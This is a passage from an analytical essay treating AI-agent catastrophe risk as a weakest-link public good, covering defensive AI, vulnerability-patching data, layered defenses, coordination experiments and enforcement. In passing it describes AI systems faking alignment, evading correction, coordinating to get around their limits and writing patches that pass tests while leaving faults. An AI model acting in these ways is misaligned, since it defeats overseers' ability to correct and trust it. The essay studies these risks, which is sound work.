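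Barak also points to the COVID-19 lockdowns as proof that governments can act quickly and harshly in an emergency, but lockdowns might not help much against a microbe that also killed crops. Even a finite k can be out of reach, as it would have been for people trying to deflect an asteroid in 1825.

Another reply was that defenders have to succeed against every dangerous technology, perhaps within a few years. If they have a 95 percent chance against each of ten, they have only a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. Barak answers such arguments by saying that well-aligned superintelligences, if they have most of the computing power, would discover each danger first and leave people time to prepare. Critics doubted that aligned AIs would have most of it, because companies that skip safety work can move faster. Barak expects the market to reward aligned AI for being more useful, but an AI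 that only pretended to be aligned would look just as useful until it was too late.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak argues that software security is "probably defense-dominated" because AI makes it cheap to fix bugs and could give every small business a round-the-clock security team. Attackers may still benefit first, since they tend to adopt new tools sooner. Barak is less sure of the balance between attack and defense for biological weapons, and sees models' refusals to help with them mainly as a way to gain time for other defenses.

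### Defenders who need permission

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (October 2022), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues against relying on good AI. He considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and says that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, even if they were just as powerful. Attack may be easier than defense. People may also not trust a defensive AGI enough to give it the access and authority it needs, and responsible owners will hesitate to use it aggressively, while an out-of-control AGI would not be restrained in this way.

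Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building friendly AGIs that act even when people try to correct them, or setting up an enormous defense after a first AGI disaster. Byrnes thinks none of these is likely, and a badly executed version could itself be disastrous.

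Byrnes and Barak disagree more about the numbers than about the structure of the problem. Barak's condition for safety is that defenders have a dominant share of computing power and use it wisely. If they use only a tenth of it because of caution and distrust, they need ten times as much to stop the same attack, which moves them down a row in the table above.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the legal side of this handicap. The owners of defensive AI must obey the law. A private security firm can protect its clients' servers but has few rights on anyone else's. The police can act only in their own country and only after someone has broken the law. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war. Meanwhile, a rogue agent can run on hacked computers and hire people with stolen money. Some deployers may even want their agent to take over, in which case defenders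 can't count on the owner's permission to stop it. Defenders do have advantages, such as public trust, legal access to money and the cooperation of the authorities, and the essay does not conclude which side is stronger overall.

Giving the defender more freedom would remove part of the handicap and create another risk. "Stop every rogue agent" is a goal with no end, so an agent that pursued it without limits would itself be a maximizing agent. If it has a yearly chance g of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

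P = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − p(1 − d))^D

If g and p are both 1 percent and d is 99 percent, the defender cuts the risk with 100 defectors from 63 to 2 percent. With only one defector, it raises the risk slightly, from 1 to 1.01 percent. A powerful defender is therefore most useful when compliance is poor, and when nearly all agents comply, there is reason to keep defensive agents bounded too.

A defense also has to hold against every kind of attack that could be decisive. The same essay calls this the "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in one domain and that is enough for a takeover, defending the others does not help. Suppose the defense stops 99.9 percent of attempts through hacking, 99 percent through physical attacks and 50 percent through biology. An agent capable of all three will choose biology, so d is effectively 50 percent, and 100 defectors still pose a yearly risk of 39 percent.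 One excellent defense may be enough within a domain, but overall protection depends on the weakest domain. The essay rates biology as already strongly favoring attackers.

### 37,966 findings and 629 patches

Software security already uses defensive AI on a large scale, which provides a partial test of both arguments. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in the academic test CyberGym in early 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

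Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. On November 2 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

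In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck found even fewer repairs. It counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15.

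The two counts of repairs differ because, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its review with an advertisement. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, but it is still only 12 percent of the reports, up from 6 percent in May, when Anthropic counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Over the same period, the number of reported findings without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

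Some of those reports don't need a patch. Most of the 5,087 went to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings assessed by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers therefore have good reason to check reports before acting on them, so Byrnes's problem of trust already exists in a mild form.

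AI can also write repairs, but not yet reliably for hard cases. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws in real software. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing what the program did. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Six difficult flaws are not a representative sample, though a capable attacker might look for flaws like these.

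Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot problem, because once somebody has found it and told the maintainer, a second discovery adds nothing. Anthropic's ledger contains 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic's own models had found twice. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but that definition doesn't support this reading. Garrity's earlier review does include 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

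Installing the repair can be a weakest-link problem. A patch protects only the computers that have it, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not show how widely they have been installed. Suppose a company has 500 computers, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being up to date, and an intruder needs only one that isn't. The chance that all 500 are up to date is less than 1 percent. If each computer holds only its owner's data, the total harm is the sum of the harm to each owner, and 99 percent installation prevents 99 percent of it. But if 1 percent of a million computers lack the patch, a self-copying agent still has 10,000 computers it could run on.

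The overall strength of the defense, d, is roughly the product of the success rates of its stages. If AI finds 95 percent of the flaws attackers would use, maintainers repair 80 percent of those in time and users install 80 percent of the repairs, then d is about 61 percent. Perfect discovery would raise d only to 64 percent, while 95 percent installation would raise it to 72 percent. With 100 defectors and a p of 1 percent each, a d of 61 percent still leaves a yearly risk of about 32 percent. A best-shot defense can therefore bring back the compliance problem it was supposed to solve, because it relies on millions of computer owners to install repairs instead of relying on deployers to comply.

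Barak's 2026 essay calls this difficulty the "schlep factor". Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every patch and check every setting, and Barak expects AI agents to take over the work. Some evidence suggests that the delay is more organizational than technical, since companies that control their own software have sped up considerably. Anthropic reported in the spring that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

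Slow repair has also done little visible damage so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly registered flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and found that attackers had used two of them. This is reassuring about today's attackers, who have plenty of easier targets, but less so about an agent that can find the other flaws itself and keeps trying until one works. On this evidence, Barak is probably right that AI can favor defenders in software over the long run, but the advantage depends on people and institutions that move much more slowly than the models.

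### Ten layers with the same hole

Since no single defense is close to perfect, most proposals combine several. Safety engineers compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let an accident through only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, nine of them add no protection and the combined failure rate is still 10 percent.

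A small overlap does most of the damage. If each layer fails with probability f, and β is again the fraction of failures with a shared cause, then L layers all fail with probability

F = βf + (1 − βf)((1 − β)f)^L

| Layers (f = 10%) | Independent (β = 0) | A tenth shared (β = 0.1) | Fully shared (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

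When layers share a tenth of their failures, ten of them do no better than two independent layers, and adding more of the same kind after the third helps little. The share of attempts stopped can't exceed 1 − βf, or 99 percent in this case. Defenders can improve on that only by reducing the overlap or making each layer more reliable.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven methods of aligning AI (getting it to do what people intend) would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or an AI that behaves well in training only to avoid correction. Three of the methods are relatively cheap and easy to use: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The same five conditions would defeat all three, so a company that used them together would have three safeguards with largely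 the same weaknesses.

Some combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs expose each other's errors to a human judge, which could reveal an AI that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, could fail against such an AI, but it should withstand several conditions that would defeat debate. Both remain vulnerable to a model that learns the wrong lesson from its training and behaves differently in new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reason about where the methods are likely to fail together but don't measure how often they do, so their analysis can't supply a value for β.

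This matters for defense because companies train defensive agents with much the same methods as the agents they have to stop. If a defector's agent turns dangerous because of a fault in its model, a defensive agent that runs on the same model may share it. Barak suggests that defenders could protect many different systems through a common layer of AI, which would make updates much easier to install. But a flaw in that layer would expose all the systems that rely on it.

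Barak partly answers this in the 2026 essay. When current models go wrong, they usually do their assigned task badly or too eagerly rather than secretly work toward an unrelated goal. A model assigned to monitor another should therefore do that job and not conspire with it, even if the two are copies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face together in July don't refute Barak, because they were all trying to pass the same kind of test and none was assigned to monitor the others. But a monitor that tries to do its job can still miss what its copy misses. Using a monitor from a different company should reduce this overlap, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even across companies, which suggests that this will help less as models improve.

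## Do groups reach full compliance when the least careful member decides the outcome?

Because defenses are imperfect, safety still depends on how many deployers comply, and Hirshleifer's work gives reason to hope that most would do so voluntarily. Under summation, a driver who keeps driving still benefits from the cleaner air when neighbors cut back. In Hirshleifer's weakest-link example, Anarchia, a citizen who skimps on the dyke floods their own house along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer therefore expected free riding to be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best-shot.

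Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook game that captures the reasoning. Contributing costs a player 1, and each of two players receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute. One player's payoffs are:

| | Other player contributes | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 1 | −1 |
| Does not contribute | 0 | 0 |

In a two-player weakest-link game, a player who expects the other to contribute does best by contributing too, because neither benefits unless both contribute. In a summation game, by contrast, if each contribution takes 1 from the player who makes it and gives each player 0.8, contributing leaves a player 0.2 worse off whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both contributed.

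The weakest-link game has a second stable outcome, in which nobody contributes. Economists call both outcomes Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Which one to aim for depends on trust. If a player thinks the other will contribute with probability q, contributing earns 2q − 1 on average, so it pays only when q is above 50 percent. With n players who must all contribute, and who decide independently, the condition becomes

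2q^(n−1) ≥ 1

In a group of ten, each player needs to be about 93 percent sure that each of the others will comply, and in a group of 1,000, 99.93 percent sure. Raising the benefit from 2 to 1,000 lowers the requirement for the larger group only to 99.3 percent. A large group can therefore fail even if none of its members wants to free-ride.

### Varian's model of matching effort

In the textbook game, players either contribute or don't. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, lets effort take any value. Varian was thinking of programmers and system administrators whose work keeps a computer system running. Member i puts in effort x_i at a cost of c_i per unit and gains v_i if the system works. The chance that it works, P, rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less. Under the weakest-link rule, member 1's expected payoff is

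v₁P(min(x₁, x₂)) − c₁x₁

Member 1 would choose effort x̄₁ if nobody else's effort mattered. At x̄₁, one more unit of effort adds as much expected value as it costs, so v₁P′(x̄₁) = c₁. Member 1's best response is then min(x₂, x̄₁), which means matching member 2's effort up to a maximum of x̄₁. Every pair of equal efforts from zero up to the smaller of x̄₁ and x̄₂ is an equilibrium. Both members prefer the highest of these, which Varian treats as the likely outcome.

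Suppose P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), both members value success at 1, and effort costs the first member 0.01 per unit and the second 0.20. Acting alone, the first would choose 99 percent reliability and the second 80 percent. In the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule, neither free-rides, but reliability is only 80 percent because the first member gains nothing from effort the second won't match. Varian shows that, in general, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level. Under summation, the member with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the other free-rides, but reliability in this example is higher, at 99 percent.

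The 80 percent is also worse than the pair could do by cooperating. Their combined payoff is highest at a reliability of 89.5 percent. The second member would lose by making the extra effort, but the first would gain more than enough to pay for it. (Varian works out which liability rule could close this gap.)

Under weakest-link, adding members makes the outcome worse if their costs differ. When everyone values success equally, the highest cost in the group determines the level of effort, and a newcomer can raise that cost but never lower it. Under summation the lowest cost matters, so newcomers can only help. If members are identical, group size makes no difference under weakest-link, and the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group. Larger groups do worse because their members usually vary more. If one deployer in 1,000 finds restraint too costly to be worth any effort, a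 group of ten has a 1 percent chance of including such a deployer, and a group of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance.

Varian finds a more hopeful result when members act in turn and can see earlier members' choices. The first member knows that the second will match any effort up to x̄₂, so it has no reason to settle for one of the worse equilibria, and the pair reaches the best one.

Members often can't see each other's costs, however. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, consider two countries trying to keep weapons from a common enemy, who will go to whichever country guards them less well. Each country knows only its own costs. A country with low costs would like to do a lot, but the other might have high costs, and then the extra effort would be wasted. So it does less than it would if it knew, even in the best equilibrium. In a two-member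 version of one of their examples, the members reach on average a third of the level they would want if effort were free, compared with half if they knew each other's costs.

Talking can fix this if members can report their exact costs. Barbieri and Malueg find that such members have no reason to lie, and do as well as if the costs were public. If members can only send a vague message about whether their costs are likely to be high or low, they no longer report honestly. A company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously is closer to the vague message.

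### What people did in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran the first tests of Hirshleifer's predictions, having people play under all three aggregation rules. The results strongly confirmed the predictions when players moved in turn. When players chose simultaneously, as in a sealed-bid auction, they made only partial progress toward the best outcome.

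Larger groups did much worse. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 Texas undergraduates choose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round, without talking. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff in dollars as

0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

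If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the students usually learned only the lowest effort. The researchers then varied the cost of effort and the size of the group:

| Group | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 students | $0.10 | 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
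| Same students, effort free | $0.00 | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
| Same students, cost restored | $0.10 | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |

Nearly all the students chose 7 when effort was free, so they understood the game. But they lacked confidence that all 15 others would choose 7. A student who expects everyone else to choose either 7 or 1 should pick 7 over 1 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will pick 7. That takes 50 percent confidence in the partner in a pair, but about 95 percent confidence in each of the others in a group of 16. Fixed pairs also let a student choose 7 for a few rounds and wait for the partner to follow.

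Two details are discouraging for restraint norms. Groups that had made almost perfect effort for several rounds did not keep it up once effort cost money again. If restraint sacrifices little profit while agents are weak, good behavior in those years may not predict how deployers will behave when restraint means giving up substantial profit. Announcing everyone's choices after each round also seems to have made little difference in the few groups where the researchers tried it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players benefited from a different kind of transparency, in which they saw what others had done before making their own choice.

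In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players what minimum effort they expected from the others and found that many took the lead by choosing a higher one. But under a strict weakest-link rule, a leader's extra effort doesn't improve the group's outcome until every follower raises their effort too.

### A catastrophe at 150 poker chips

An experiment inspired by climate change comes closer to the stakes of a restraint norm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither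 was binding.

This is a threshold game rather than a weakest-link one because the contributions add up. But if a group aims for exactly 150 chips, every member's share becomes necessary, as in a weakest-link game. A fair share of 15 chips costs €6. If the other nine members have bought theirs, buying the last 15 saves a member €15. Groups avoided the catastrophe in 18 of 20 games, including all ten in which the size of the loss was uncertain. In each of the two failures, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

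Cooperation collapsed in another 20 games, where a spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after students had bought theirs. Sixteen groups bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain. The other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of it, and all four fell short of the threshold. Students pledged about 16 chips each on average but bought about eight.

The payoffs explain why. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 that every chip returns, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the group gains €2. An uncertain threshold therefore gives players a reason to free ride even if they trust the others to contribute, whereas the obstacle with a known threshold is trust. The last €1 chip would pay for itself only if the range of possible thresholds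 were narrower than about 16 chips. This fits the finding in Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, that groups succeed when the uncertainty is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp change in between.

Experiments disagree about the effect of uncertain thresholds. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) compares the two rules directly and found that uncertainty did not affect contributions under summation but was especially harmful under weakest-link, where nobody can make up for one person's low contribution. Non-binding pledges helped under both rules, and more under weakest-link. The results for summation may differ between studies because the payoffs differ. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and suggests that even an uncertain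 threshold is better than none.

Like the students with the spinning wheel, deployers of AI agents face an unknown threshold, because nobody knows how many maximizing agents society can withstand. Deployers are worse off in some respects, since nobody can give them a range as narrow as the students' 100 to 200.

### Language models choose high effort more often

Several recent experiments tested language models instead of students. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 openly available models in six economic games. In their weakest-link game, ten players chose an effort from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds, and each earned twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. The models came close to the best possible outcome 64 percent of the time, making this the easiest of the six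 games. They did so 2.4 percent of the time in a public goods game where contributions add up. People who play weakest-link games usually drop to an average effort of 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds.

Hirshleifer would have predicted the gap between 64 and 2.4 percent, although the games also differ in other ways. Larger models did better overall, as did models told to think about the other players' reasoning. Group size made no clear difference, but Kumar and colleagues tried only a narrow range of sizes. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models choose efficient efforts in such games more consistently than people do.

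One likely reason is that copies of a model tend to choose alike. If nine independent players each pick the high effort with 90 percent probability, all nine do so only 39 percent of the time. If the nine are copies that nearly always agree, all nine do so close to 90 percent of the time. But *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) casts some doubt on how far this tendency extends. It tested whether copies of a model could coordinate without communicating when they knew they were playing against themselves. Pairs usually beat the score expected from standard equilibrium play. Teams were far less reliable, and with three possible actions most models scored below the equilibrium score.

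These results apply only partly to a restraint norm, because the deployer decides whether an agent has a limited goal before the agent makes any choices. Players in the games are also told the payoffs, so they don't have to judge whether the danger is real. And coordination can serve any purpose, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got around their limits by coordinating.

### What the tea shop's owner stands to lose

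The theory assumes that shirking endangers the shirker enough to matter. Whether this holds for a deployer depends on p. If D other deployers are already defecting, one more defector raises the yearly risk of catastrophe by

p(1 − p)^D

Suppose the tea shop's owner would make an extra $20,000 a year with a maximizing agent, and values their own survival at $10 million. The owner's expected yearly loss from defecting, counting only their own life, is:

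| Other defectors | If p = 1% | If p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $36,600 | $100 |
| 160 | $20,000 | $100 |
| 500 | $660 | $99 |
| 999 | $4 | $99 |

When p is 1 percent, this is a weakest-link problem of the kind Hirshleifer described. The owner should comply only if fewer than about 160 others defect. Among 1,000 identical deployers, compliance would therefore tend to rise to 100 percent if it starts above about 84 percent, and fall to zero if it starts below that. When p is one in 100,000, the owner gains by defecting whatever the others do, and is a free rider like any driver in a smoggy city. If each of eight billion people values survival as the owner does, the shop's $20,000 gain then imposes an expected loss of about $800 billion on everyone else. Owners therefore have a strong incentive to comply voluntarily only when a single defector is very dangerous.

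Even then, it works only on people who believe in the danger. An owner who thinks p is 0.001 percent will act on the right-hand column even if the true figure is 1 percent. Everyone in Anarchia accepts that the sea can flood the island, but estimates of p differ widely, and the owners who stand to make the most money have a motive to believe the low ones.

Deployers also gain different amounts from defecting. A firm whose owner would make an extra $1 million a year should defect even if nobody else does, since the owner's expected loss is never more than $100,000. This firm is Varian's member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Under a strict weakest-link rule, its defection alone would remove the tea shop's reason to comply, but here that takes 160 defectors.

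The tea shop's owner also has to guess how many others are defecting, because outsiders can't see an agent's goal or budget, and a small firm with a maximizing agent has no reason to announce it. Owners therefore can't observe each other's choices before making their own, as Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects could in the sequential games where they did so well. A rumor that a fifth of deployers are cheating could persuade an owner to defect even if the true share is 2 percent, and each owner who acts on the rumor brings the true share closer to a fifth.

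Brooks raises a different objection to the theory. Anarchia's more nervous citizens could build a dyke all the way around their own land and be safe whatever their neighbors did. The objection also applies to lesser harms from AI agents. A bank that buys better security against break-ins has less reason to care whether other firms restrain their agents. But no one can buy private protection against a catastrophe that kills everyone, so on this point the weakest-link theory fits the worst case better than it fits Hirshleifer's own island.

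### When the most optimistic deployer decides

A norm can fail even when no one is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, opens with a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. All the scientists may want what is best for the world. But when each can act alone, the one who thinks most highly of the action decides for all of them, and that person is likely to overestimate its value.

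Suppose a number of charitable laboratories each consider running a maximizing agent to search for cures. Taking the risk into account, such an agent does the world more harm than good, by 2 units. Each laboratory makes its own estimate of the net benefit. The estimates are right on average, but they scatter around −2 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A laboratory runs the agent if its estimate comes out above zero. The chance that at least one does so is:

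| True net harm | 1 laboratory | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 3 units | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| 4 units | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

With 1,000 laboratories and a net harm of 2 units, about 23 run the agent by mistake. Compliance is then 97.7 percent even though everyone means well, and if p is 1 percent, the yearly risk is about 21 percent. Varian's result that group size does no harm when members are identical therefore depends on the members agreeing about the facts. If their estimates differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone who goes ahead, even if all members have the same interests and costs.

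A laboratory that understands the curse can correct for it by requiring a wider margin. For 1,000 laboratories together to have the same 2.3 percent chance of a mistake as a single one, each would have to hold back unless its estimate was above about +2.1. They would then also reject many beneficial agents.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also recommend that people in this position talk to each other and lean toward what the group would decide. If five laboratories act separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 11 percent. That chance falls to about 0.01 percent if all five follow a majority vote, because three of them would have to make the same mistake.

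Voting works this well only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the laboratories get their estimates from AI advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, like those of the forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Among 1,000 laboratories acting separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from almost 100 percent to about 31 percent, because extreme optimists are rarer. But the chance that a majority approves the agent rises from practically zero to about 1 percent. A vote also binds only the laboratories that accept the result, and those that think the others are too timid have the least reason to accept it.

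## What would near-universal enforcement require, and what would it cost?

Some deployers will ignore both votes and appeals, and somebody then has to enforce the norm against them. When D defectors remain, making one of them comply lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe by

p(1 − p)^(D − 1)

If each defector has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, removing one of 100 defectors lowers the yearly risk by 0.37 percentage points, while removing the last one lowers it by a full point. Each removal therefore makes the next one more effective. If the harms from each defector simply add up, every removal reduces the total equally. Under a strict weakest-link rule, only removing the last defector reduces the risk.

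The last defectors are also the hardest to find. Suppose there are a million deployers and inspectors choose at random whom to check. Anyone they catch complies from then on, but deployers who pass may need to be checked again, because they can change an agent's goal the day after a visit. When 1,000 defectors remain, finding one takes about 1,000 checks, and finding the last one takes about a million.

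| Defectors | Checks needed | Fall in yearly risk (p = 1%) | Fall per million checks | Additive harm prevented per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100 | 2.3 million | 37 points | 16 points | 39% |
| 100 to 10 | 2.3 million | 54 points | 24 points | 4% |
| 10 to 1 | 1.9 million | 8.6 points | 4.4 points | 0.5% |
| 1 to 0 | 1 million | 1 point | 1 point | 0.1% |

Finding the last defector reduces risk 2.7 times as much as finding one when a hundred remain, but it takes 100 times as many checks. As fewer defectors remain, the benefit per check rises at first and then falls steeply, whereas for additive harm it falls from the start.

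At $1,000 a check, finding the last defector costs about $1 billion, which may still be a bargain. If everyone on earth values survival as highly as the tea shop's owner does, removing that defector is worth $800 trillion when p is 1 percent and $800 billion when p is one in 100,000. On these figures, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, and the harm to liberty and peace matters more.

### Smallpox and the value of reaching zero

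Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, and the World Health Organization declared it gone in 1980. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, a study of the campaign against guinea worm, cites estimates that the end of smallpox prevents 1.5 million deaths a year in developing countries and is worth about $1,070 million a year worldwide. Industrialized countries save about $350 million of this by no longer vaccinating.

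As long as smallpox survived anywhere, people elsewhere had a reason to keep vaccinating. Cutting cases by 99 percent would have saved most of the lives but little of the vaccination budget. Hopkins, Ijaz and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Reply to: Rethinking disease eradication*. Eradication means no cases anywhere, permanently, whereas "elimination as a public health problem" means that few cases remain and control measures have to continue. Ending the last case of smallpox was therefore especially valuable because it let everyone stop paying for protection.

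A restraint norm offers no such saving, because a deployer who complies today can defect tomorrow. Inspectors would have to keep working even after they caught the last defector, whereas smallpox stays away once nobody is passing it on. In Hopkins and colleagues' terms, a norm can achieve elimination at best, at least until somebody finds a way to make maximizing agents safe.

Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls a smallpox program that had five years to stop transmission in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. A year and a half in, its staff switched from mass vaccination to surveillance and containment, finding outbreaks and stopping them from spreading. They still reached zero on time and under budget. Inspectors of AI agents might likewise do better to follow leads than to try to raise compliance among all agents. If tips make them ten times as likely to pick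 a defector, they need a tenth as many checks to find one. But smallpox causes a visible rash, whereas a maximizing agent can look like any other from the outside.

Near-universal enforcement is also hard to sustain. Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, use the polio campaign to argue that aiming for zero cases leads to long, complex programs that threaten the commitment of funders, health workers and governments. Polio patients at least remind people why the campaign exists. A restraint norm against a catastrophe that has never happened would have to keep its funding without such reminders.

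### A camera around every neck

The most direct way to find defectors is to watch everyone. Bostrom argues that if a technology let small groups cause mass destruction, states would need "preventive policing", the capacity to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing such an act. Deterrence would not be enough, because a few people would go ahead even if capture were certain.

As an example, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output. Bostrom thinks it might save money by preventing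 ordinary crime.

Since the tags would record what people type, they could reveal the goals deployers give their agents. But even an accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a million deployers are defectors, and the software flags 99 percent of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 defectors and 9,990 compliant deployers, so about ten innocent people face an investigation for each guilty one. Ten defectors escape, and if p is 1 percent, they still pose a yearly risk of 9.6 percent. Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but public support would be much harder to win before any disaster.

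Partial success against people who want destruction would also do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from an easily made weapon of mass destruction by only 5 to 10 percent. Nobody knows whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers covers about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5 to 10 percent of the range if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders. Each further halving would reduce the risk by about the same amount, so going from two attackers to one would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 500.

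Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and leave people with unpopular beliefs no anonymity. It would also have to cover every country, because a state that refused out of concern for privacy would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state endangers its neighbors by sheltering pirates. That calls for some form of global governance, and if a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival government left to show a better way. Bostrom does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

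A surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead, so waiting until the danger is obvious might be too late. One compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Whoever controlled it would then have a tool of oppression ready for use, and later governments might find it hard to dismantle.

Additive harms, such as pollution, require much less enforcement. Authorities can punish polluters after the fact, and for a problem like global warming Bostrom considers it "tolerable if a few of them slip through the cracks". Only harms that a handful of people could cause require the near-perfect interception that makes preventive policing so intrusive.

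### Paying for carelessness

Deployers would need less monitoring if the law gave them an incentive to be careful. Varian compares two ways to do this. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm from a failure however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its effort fell short of a standard of due care set by a court.

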